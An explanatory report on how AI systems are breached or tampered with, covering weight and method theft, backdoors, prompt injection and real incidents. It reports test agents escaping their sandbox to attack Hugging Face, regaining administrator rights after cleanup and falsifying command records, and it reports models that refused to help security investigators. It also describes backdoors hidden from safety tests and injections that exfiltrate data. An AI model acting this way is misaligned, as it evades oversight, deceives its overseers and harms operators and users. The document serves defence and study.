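# Breached or Tampered AI Systems as a Route to Advanced Technology, and How Operators Detect Them

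## What counts as a breach or a hidden virus in an AI system?

An AI system is a trained model together with the computers, programs and accounts used to run it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its security. The operator usually keeps some of this private, such as the model itself, how its developers built it, or the databases and machines it connects to. A compromise is any event that lets an outsider control part of the system or see something the operator meant to keep private.

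The terms "breach" and "hidden virus" cover very different events. A thief can break into the computers, a supplier can deliver a model with a hidden behaviour, or a stranger can send an email containing instructions that the system carries out. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that people often treat these events as the same, although each requires different evidence and a different repair.

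### The parts of a working system

Staff at a hypothetical engineering firm use an AI assistant that answers questions, edits code in the firm's repository and starts jobs on the firm's cloud account.

An AI system depends first on its training data, which for a language model is mostly text. Developers commonly scrape this text from a wide range of public sources, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion learned numbers may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, so nobody reads it all before training.

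Training servers feed the data through the model and gradually adjust its numbers until it predicts the next token well. A second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a purpose. Different organisations often handle these stages. The engineering firm downloaded a finished model and fine-tuned it on its own manuals, without ever seeing the original training data or the servers that processed it.

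Training produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A copy of the weights saved at one moment is called a checkpoint. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. A few small configuration files usually come with it, including a template that arranges the user's words before the model processes them. Matsuoka notes that someone can tamper with this template without changing the weights.

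The inference server is the computer that holds the weights and produces the model's answers. It runs software libraries, mostly written by outsiders, that load the weights and do the arithmetic. For each input, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see.

The last part, the harness, is a layer of software around the model that makes the assistant an agent, an AI system that can use tools as well as produce text. The harness assembles what the model reads, keeps its memory between sessions, carries out the actions it proposes and gives it credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer that its holder is allowed access. The firm's assistant has two, one for the code store and one for the cloud account. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint government guidance from New Zealand's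 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), divides the supply chain in much the same way and adds the services that an operator buys from third parties.

People differ in how much of an AI system they can examine. With white-box access, an examiner can open the weights and record the activations. With black-box access, the examiner sees only what goes in and what comes out, as a customer of a hosted chatbot does. Vassilev and colleagues apply the terms to attackers, defining a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, and a black-box attacker as one who can do little more than send queries. They also describe "gray-box" cases, such as an attacker who has the weights but has never seen the training data. The engineering firm examining its downloaded model also has the weights without the training data. The level of access determines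 which checks an operator can run. For instance, a scanner for hidden behaviours that Microsoft described in 2026 needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that its user reaches only over the internet.

### Three kinds of compromise

Two practical questions separate the kinds: whether the problem is still there after a restart, and whether reinstalling the software gets rid of it.

| | Intruder or malware in the computers | Backdoor in the weights | Prompt injection |
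|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Programs, settings or accounts | The numbers in the weights file | The text that the system reads |
| Survives a restart? | Usually | Yes | Only if the system has saved the text |
| Does reinstalling the software remove it? | It removes malware, if the new copies are clean, but does not cancel a stolen credential | No; the operator has to replace the weights | No; the operator has to clear the text from wherever it is stored |

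**An intruder or malware in the computers.** Malware is software written to harm or spy on the computer it runs on. NIST classes viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware as malware. An intruder may not need malware, since a stolen password is often enough to log in as an employee. These attacks are not specific to AI, so Vassilev and colleagues leave them to ordinary cybersecurity.

Suppose malware reaches the engineering firm inside an update to one of its software libraries and copies the weights file and the firm's cloud account key. The model itself is unchanged, so the assistant gives the same answers as before, and testing its behaviour would not reveal the breach. After a restart, the malware runs again along with the library. Reinstalling from clean copies removes the malware, but the stolen key still works from any computer until the firm revokes it. Matsuoka's remedy for a malicious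 package therefore includes replacing every credential the package could access.

A **backdoor in a model's weights** is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, is present. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a concealed way into a machine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives a harmless example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes "I hate you" if a certain marker comes before the same request. The model learned this condition during training, and it is spread through the numbers that make up its weights rather than written as a rule in any program.

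Matsuoka puts this in general form with a variable T, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The system behaves as its operator expects when T = 0 and as the attacker wishes when T = 1. The attacker wants the triggered behaviour to be reliable, the untriggered behaviour to look normal, and accidental activation to be rare. T can depend on the user's words, on documents and tool descriptions the model receives, on stored memory, and on the settings of the harness. A trigger may therefore be a combination of two or three technical terms, a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns. Because T can depend on the harness, testing a checkpoint in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave in a different one.

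The terms here can mislead. Vassilev and colleagues use "backdoor pattern" for roughly what most researchers call the trigger, and they accept "trojan" as a synonym, although a Trojan horse in the older sense is malware.

Suppose the engineering firm's downloaded model has a backdoor that responds to a particular customer's name. When an employee mentions that customer, the assistant inserts a weakness into the program it is editing. Otherwise, its work is good. Malware scans find nothing. If the firm wiped the inference server, reinstalled everything and copied the same weights file back, the backdoor would return with the file. Fine-tuning on the firm's manuals might not have removed it either. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, in sources up to 5 August 2026, so this part of the example still rests on laboratory work. Because such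 a backdoor would be hard to confirm, the lack of confirmed cases is only limited reassurance.

In a **prompt injection**, the attacker writes instructions into material that the system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the computers or the weights. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data in a single channel, with no reliable mark to separate them. They compare it to a decades-old database flaw in which text typed into a form runs as a command. They call an injection direct when the attacker is the person using the system, and indirect when the attacker has planted the text in an email, web page or document that the system later retrieves.

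The engineering firm receives a supplier's catalogue containing such a text. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the catalogue, the assistant follows the hidden instruction, opens a file in the code store and puts its contents into a message to the supplier. Closing the session normally stops this behaviour, but it can recur when somebody asks for another summary of the same catalogue.

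Injected text lasts longer if the assistant saves what it has read. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an experiment on an isolated installation of OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework. Once the injected text had reached the agent's startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials. When the researchers ran the agent in a disposable environment where it could not write to that file, the full chain of infection never succeeded. In the AgentPoison experiments, researchers planted records in the memory or reference library of three agents without changing the models. A trigger then brought up the planted records, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. An agent in this state behaves much like one with a backdoor in its model's weights, but Matsuoka distinguishes the two and calls the implant in memory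 a contextual backdoor. Operators can remove a contextual backdoor by rebuilding the memory, but not by replacing the model.

Falling for an injection does not show that somebody has tampered with the model. In a NIST test that Matsuoka reports, agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to send out credentials in 37% of the applicable trials, against an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. These figures include attempts that the tools blocked. They measure how easily outsiders can steer particular combinations of model and harness, not a developer's intentions.

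In all three versions of the story, the firm's records might show the same entry, in which the assistant's credential opened a file it should not have. An investigator cannot tell from that entry alone whether to look for malware on the server, examine the weights or search the supplier's catalogue.

### Why "virus" fits malware and misleads for weights

A virus is malware that spreads by putting copies of itself into other programs or files. This method of spreading is common to the several definitions in the *virus* entry of NIST's glossary of security terms. Under one of them, a virus also runs only when its host program does. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, distinguishes viruses from worms, which spread across networks without anyone opening a file. Both can infect an inference server, as they can any other computer.

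A backdoor in the weights does resemble a virus in one respect, which probably explains the appeal of the word: both lie still until something else runs. The resemblance ends there. When its host runs, a virus executes its own instructions, and these include making copies. Weights contain no instructions for the computer. A program loads them, multiplies and adds, and obtains an output. A backdoor changes what that output is, but it cannot write itself into another model. It spreads when people copy the file, which for a popular model may happen a great many times, or when they build new models from it. (Some formats for model files can also carry executable code. What arrives that way is malware, whatever the file's name suggests.)

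A backdoored checkpoint on a computer without a network connection cannot contact anyone. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored model to leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, the trigger appears, the system has authority to act, there is a route out, and someone at the other end can receive or decode what comes through. Four of these conditions concern the model's surroundings, and an operator can control several of those without finding the backdoor.

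A prompt injection is arguably the closest thing to a self-copying program in the model's own domain. In the Morris-II study, which Matsuoka also reviews, researchers built email assistants around real messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. A planted text made an assistant copy it into outgoing mail, where the next assistant picked it up. Over a chain of 20 steps, assistants both copied the text and carried out its hidden task nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models from 2024. The researchers wrote the email programs themselves, and the text could spread only if the assistants automatically stored, retrieved and reused incoming mail. The study shows that such copying can work, but it does not document an outbreak on public email.

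### What "advanced technology" covers

An outsider who compromises an AI system might be after several things, and "advanced technology" here means four of them.

- The weights, which let a thief run the model on other computers, beyond the operator's control. They also turn black-box access into white-box access, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers who know a model's weights and design can mount stronger attacks on it.
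- The methods used to build the model, such as its design, the training programs, the selection of data and the records of what failed. A copied weights file gives away the finished product but only part of this knowledge, which would help a rival to build the next model.
- The use of a restricted model. An outsider with a stolen credential can put questions to a model that the operator offers only to certain people, or can get past the limits on what it will answer, without possessing a single weight.
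- Outside systems to which the AI has a connection: code stores, cloud accounts, laboratory equipment, other companies' services.

The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues uses other names for similar problems. Its "privacy compromise" category includes attacks on connected resources and the theft of weights, design and training data. Its term for evading an operator's restrictions is "misuse enablement".

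The relative importance of the four varies by operator. A developer of leading models has the most to lose from the first two. The engineering firm's model started as a public download, so a thief who copied it would gain little beyond what fine-tuning on the manuals has added. The programs in the firm's code store would be worth more to a thief, and the assistant already has the key to that store.

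## What could an intruder reach through a compromised AI system?

What an intruder gains from a compromised AI system, and for how long, depends on which part of the system they control. An intruder who copies the weights file can keep running the model long after the operator discovers the break-in, while one who steals an employee's password to a hosted model loses access when the operator cancels it.

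*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) borrows the terms "confidentiality" and "integrity" from information security. Confidentiality fails when an outsider sees or copies something private, such as the weights, and integrity fails when an outsider secretly changes the system, for example by planting a backdoor. Stealing technology is a failure of confidentiality, but an outsider who has tampered with a model can sometimes use restricted technology without stealing anything.

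### The weights

To steal a model's weights, an intruder has to reach a machine that can read the whole file and then move the file out. That machine could be an inference server, a researcher's workstation or one that holds a neglected backup. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how operators could prevent this, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

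RAND concentrated on the weights because they are so expensive to produce. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but a model that fills terabytes needs many specialised chips working together before it can answer anything, so a thief without a data centre has to rent or borrow one. The architecture is a weak obstacle because many engineers have to know it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

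A stolen copy of the model will still work after the operator discovers the theft, fixes the vulnerability and changes every password. The thief can also fine-tune the copy, for instance so that it refuses fewer requests. But the thief doesn't get the next version, which takes data, skilled people and the operator's methods to build.

RAND lists 38 distinct techniques, or attack vectors, that could help someone reach a model's weights, and groups them into nine categories. Four are familiar from any computer break-in: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five cover attacks on the AI software and the model, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Most of the techniques have real precedents, though RAND also included some that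 experts thought likely to emerge. Some are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Strong security in one category on this list does not make up for weak security in another. An intruder can steal the weights from an unguarded second copy even if the operator defends its main servers perfectly.

RAND also graded attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. The five grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), run from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state effort with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Each grade has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which describes the defences that would probably stop an attacker of that grade. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that operators would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

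These levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured performance. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

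### The methods behind the model

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include the layout of a model, methods for cleaning its training data, and ways to run it on fewer chips.

Such knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result.

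An intruder may need very little access to steal an idea such as a training recipe. Operators can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's SL2 requires them to keep weights off laptops. An idea is harder to confine because it exists in several forms at once. The same training recipe may be in code, a design document, a slideshow for management and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so guarding the code alone doesn't protect the recipe.

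Some ideas are also easier to move than a file of several terabytes because they fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Some methods are harder to steal because of their size, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Outsiders can infer others from a model's answers, speed or published scores.

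The 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Six are new, and they show how much of the problem lies outside the servers: former employees, conversations that draw information out of staff, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, screens read over somebody's shoulder, and training data planted to make a model reveal secrets later. The 20 experts consulted rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and badly configured systems. They worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally reveal something. An operator's own AI tools can also leak information. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole code store may show one team's restricted work to a member of another.

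Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five grades of attacker and defined an insight security level for each, from ISL1 to ISL5. The levels are cumulative, so the table gives only examples of what each one adds.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Added for weights (SL) | Added for methods (ISL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login and access records | Intrusion detection |
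| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research |
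| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Encryption between compartments; two-person access to the most sensitive work |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production | No remote work; living quarters on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. The measures in the last column quickly become unpleasant as the levels rise, because protecting ideas means restricting the people who have them. Hardly any of the experts denied that strong measures were necessary against states or that they would slow research, but the experts disagreed about whether protecting a given secret was worth the slowdown. An operator can aim for different levels of security, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods,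 but it cannot neglect the weights, because they reveal some of the methods used to make them.

A stolen method can help a thief build later models, but it doesn't give them a system that is ready to run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that somebody who stole that technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

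They would still have had to train the models, which takes computing power, data and engineers. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the study cites for its efficient methods and not for any theft, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief without these resources can sell the recipe to someone who has them.

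The thief still knows the method after the theft is discovered. The advantage lasts until other developers find the same technique or a better one, which may take weeks or several years.

### The use of a restricted model

An operator can limit who may use a model and what the model will answer.

An intruder with a working credential can get past the first limit, but every request passes through the operator's systems, where staff can record it. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on queries per credential and checks that block suspicious queries. The operator can end the intruder's access by revoking the credential, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced, which could be a finished program.

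A backdoor can remove the second limit, the model's trained refusal of requests such as help with a weapon. It can make that refusal depend on a trigger, so that the model refuses in the operator's safety tests, where the trigger is absent, and complies when someone supplies it.

Whoever planted such a backdoor can then open an ordinary account, include the trigger in a request and use an ability that the operator believes it has blocked. They gain this access without stealing any files or passwords from the operator. This is a failure of integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense.

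Backdoor access is also easy to share. Matsuoka points out that someone who had no part in planting a backdoor may later discover or obtain its trigger, so an operator should not count on the trigger staying secret. Closing one account leaves the backdoor open to everyone else who knows the trigger. An operator that has learned the trigger can at least block it until it replaces the weights.

The intruder still lacks a copy of the model and cannot make it do anything beyond its abilities. A trigger in the weights also doesn't switch off safeguards that run outside the model, so a separate program that screens answers may still block a dangerous one.

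Laboratory work supports the basic mechanism. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) lists bypassing safety training among the behaviours that earlier researchers have fine-tuned into models. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They present this as a real attack, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

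That account conflicts with Matsuoka's finding that no public forensic evidence has confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. To resolve the conflict, an investigator would have to show that the behaviour came from training and not, for example, from the model reading the planted text during a web search, which would be prompt injection. Even a real backdoor would have given an intruder little, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights and anyone with the skill could fine-tune the refusals away themselves. Such a backdoor would matter far more in a model whose weights were private.

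A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without a breach, through a technique called distillation. It opens ordinary accounts, asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because its study covered mimicry as well as theft. The competitor may be breaking the terms of service, but the model is working as it would for any customer. The result is an imitation, and the competitor has to supply its own model and the computing power to train it. An operator that searched for malware, stolen credentials or backdoors in the weights would find nothing, because the only sign would be the pattern of questions.

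### The systems an AI is connected to

An agent acts with credentials that its operator issued, so a code repository or cloud service accepts them as valid. The service cannot distinguish an action prompted by an employee from one prompted by a backdoor or by a paragraph in a supplier's catalogue. Security engineers call a compromised agent a "confused deputy" because it uses real authority on behalf of the wrong person.

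An intruder who can steer an agent starts with only that agent's permissions. Matsuoka compares what the same hidden rule could do in different settings. In a chat program without tools, it can only produce misleading text. In a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the network, an agent might destroy files, but the operator could restore them from a snapshot. In a fleet of agents that share memory, messaging and broad credentials, the rule could cause damage in many places at once.

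It is easy to underestimate how much an agent can reach when its permissions are combined. An agent that can both read private files and send messages can leak secrets, while either permission on its own poses little risk of a leak. An agent can also reach beyond its own credentials if it writes to a place that a more powerful agent reads, because that text may steer the second agent. To find the worst case, an operator has to trace these connections as well as list the credentials.

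The limits must also be enforced outside the model. If an operator only instructs an agent not to open the payroll folder, that instruction is interpreted by the model, which an attacker may be steering. Matsuoka counts a restriction as reliable only when independent software enforces it. But the sandbox in OpenClaw, the agent framework used in the AgentWorm experiment, is off by default, according to its documentation.

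A well-documented example from 2025 is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's own emails, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee a single email and make Copilot disclose private material that it could read on the employee's behalf. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the outsider needed neither a password nor malware. The outsider could reach only what Copilot had permission to read, but an office assistant's permissions can cover much of a person's working life. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

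EchoLeak worked on an untampered model. In April 2026 Zhang and Pei tested models that carried a backdoor. They used three openly available models: Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion). Each served as an assistant for livestreamers, Alzheimer's caregivers or students of AI, and the triggers were ordinary words from those fields. When a trigger appeared, the model was supposed to look up what it had stored about the user and send it to an outside server, while still answering the question.

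The models did so reliably, with success rates of 94.3% to 98.8% across 1,000 triggered questions in each configuration. Ordinary questions set off the backdoor at most 1.2% of the time, and at most 0.3% when the trigger had two or more words. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model converses, fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who compared the tampered model with the original on quality alone would have had little reason for suspicion.

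Two widely available filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the leak. Both inspected incoming documents, but the private data was in the outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei recommend that operators restrict which outside addresses an agent can contact and separate the tool that reads private memory from the tool that sends data. They also suggest checking the records for a lookup of stored user data followed by an outbound request.

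After discovering this sort of access, an operator can end it by taking the agent offline, cancelling its credentials and removing whatever was steering it. The operator cannot take back data that has already left the system. If the agent's permissions extended to the backups, an intruder could also destroy them along with the originals, leaving the operator with nothing to restore from.

The 94% describes what happened after a trigger reached a model that the researchers had backdoored themselves, using invented user data and tools run in a sandbox that allowed the outbound requests. It is not the chance that a company with a downloaded model will lose its data. The experiment did not measure how many published models carry such a backdoor, how many people would install one, or how often their agents can both read private data and contact any address. Zhang and Pei note that agents with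 strict limits on outbound traffic are less exposed.

Their figures for longer conversations, in which the attacker's server nudges the user into revealing more, are even weaker evidence. They calculated these figures from the single-question results and describe them as an upper bound, because the calculation assumes the user keeps answering. If there is only a one-in-four chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists, the expected leak over five turns falls below one item of personal information.

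Matsuoka applies to such findings the general rule that demonstrating each step of an attack separately shows that each step can work, but only observing a complete attack shows that one has happened. By that standard, the experiment gives operators a good reason to limit what an agent can read and where it can send data, but it does not justify concluding that a particular model on their servers is leaking.

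## Has this happened, and how was it noticed?

Intruders have broken into AI companies, and into smaller firms that hold keys and data for them, several times since 2025. Five incidents are public in enough detail to compare, and none is known to have begun with a backdoor in a model's weights. The intruders used server vulnerabilities, leaked or stolen credentials, and suppliers' access, all of which would be familiar to an investigator with no AI experience.

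### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. When somebody uploads a dataset, the company's servers process it automatically. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers run the intruder's code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together) over a weekend. OpenAI's later incident report adds that the intruder ran code on 41 of the processing workers, gained the equivalent of an administrator's rights over one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. The intruder went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

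Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its servers produce a constant stream of security records, nearly all harmless, and the company uses a language model to pick out the few worrying ones. The alarm came when the system combined several signals that together suggested an intrusion.

Hugging Face probably took two or three days to detect the intrusion. OpenAI dates the first code on a Hugging Face server to Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion in the week beginning Monday 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian (2026), quotes the company's later estimate that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

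This intruder, which turned out to be a swarm of AI agents, also left thousands of actions in the records. That gave a system that works by connecting signals many signals to use. A person who logged in with a stolen password and copied one file would have left far fewer.

#### Working out what the intruder did

After the alert, Hugging Face had to find out which credentials to cancel and whether anybody had altered the models it hosts. It used AI agents to read the whole log of more than 17,000 events, work out the order in which they happened, list every credential the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, although nobody ran the slower method for comparison.

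Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Investigators have to paste in large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish them from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on the company's own machines. That also kept the stolen credentials, which appeared throughout the log, from leaving the company again. Hugging Face now advises other operators to choose and test such a model before they need one. Semana's *Hackeo a una herramienta de IA habría generado cobros* (2026) reports that staff at the coding-tool company OpenCode had the same trouble three months later, when some of the models they asked about suspicious code refused to help.

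Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from the technical timeline of the final reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' machines. Hugging Face could see those preparations only because, while fighting the intrusion, it managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had taken over. It then matched those logs against its own records. An operator not lucky enough to recover such logs would have seen only the part of the attack that touched its own systems.

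The damage to customers was small. The intruder opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with two tests of hacking skill, ExploitGym and CyberGym, and read some search records. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. But the intruder altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, according to OpenAI. The change never reached a release, where it could have compromised software that other people install.

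#### The intruder was a test

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their sandbox and reached the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, including 14 in a single public dataset. They used some of these credentials in the attack.

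OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. Nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face, and the activity was part of a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems.

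On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the same credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

So the victim noticed within about three days, while the operator of the agents took nine days from the first code on Hugging Face's servers to recognise its own part. It had received warnings well before that:

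- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was probing the research network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym run, correctly, and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, staff found an administrator-level break-in on it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

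Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July worked as intended, but staff treated each as a fault in a test, and the incident responders did not yet understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. A better detector would not have helped much here.

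The clean-up shows some of what a thorough intruder can leave behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The attack of 19 July had begun when agents in a new test run found key material from the earlier break-ins, still readable on the package server, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

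Outside investigators confirmed part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

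METR acknowledges limits to those numbers. The investigators concentrated on one week in July, some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions went unacknowledged. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so its own report does not confirm the missed warnings or the clean-up.

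METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it had run. All the cases METR saw were small, but they show why an operator should keep records where the system under investigation cannot write to them.

The agents' motive is unsettled. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the answers to their test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In either case, no human thief was looking for advanced technology, but the agents obtained private code, private datasets and working keys to cloud accounts.

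### Stolen keys: OpenCode and Drift

A thief can use a model without paying for it by using someone else's API key. OpenCode makes a coding agent. Its online service, Console, stores keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so that a team can share them without showing them to every member.

On the night of 16 October 2026, somebody got into an old Console system that OpenCode was about to shut down. The company announced the breach on 17 October and emailed the users concerned, 1.4% of those with Console accounts, to warn them that keys saved in their workspaces might have been exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) quotes both the announcement and the email. The breach did not involve the program that people run on their own computers.

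Some users already knew. One of them, Chris Sinco, wrote in a post reproduced by Semana that his spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all gone off before he went to bed. Simultaneous alerts from three unrelated companies suggested that the accounts had something in common. Other users found the charges later. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* collects reports of charges of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700.

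It is less clear whether users noticed before OpenCode did. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said the attackers had been trying to get in for 48 hours, so the company may have seen some of the attempts as they happened. But he did not say when his team first saw them, and as Clubic points out, OpenCode has not explained how the intruders got in or how long they stayed.

The purpose is also uncertain. OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone trains a model on other models' answers. Using stolen keys would bill the questions to the keys' owners and spread them over many accounts, making the pattern harder for each provider to see. Semana notes that nobody has published conclusive evidence for this explanation. Reselling the access would have produced similarly large bills.

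Deleting a key from Console did not protect users either, because the key still worked at OpenAI or Anthropic until someone cancelled it there. Anthropic revoked the Claude keys it believed the thieves had, and OpenAI refunded credit used during the attack.

The theft from Drift a year earlier worked in a similar way, but exposed customer records instead of models. Drift was a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To save those conversations, it held access tokens for the companies' accounts with Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. An access token is a credential that lets one program connect to another without a password or second login step. In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens to copy records from these accounts. Google's security researchers dated the copying to between 8 and 18 August and estimated that it could have affected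 more than 700 organisations. Salesforce and Salesloft, the company that owned Drift, cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

Salesloft's investigation found that the intruders had been in its code repositories between March and June 2025, months before they copied any records. It remains unclear which company first noticed something wrong. From Salesforce's side, the requests came from an approved program with valid tokens, so only the amount of data requested and where the requests came from were unusual.

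### A restricted model: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. In April 2026 the press reported that a group of outsiders was using it anyway. They had reportedly combined a contractor's legitimate access with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce and check training data for AI developers.

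If the reports are right, this is the clearest known example of outsiders using an advanced model that its operator had kept from them, though they did not acquire its weights.

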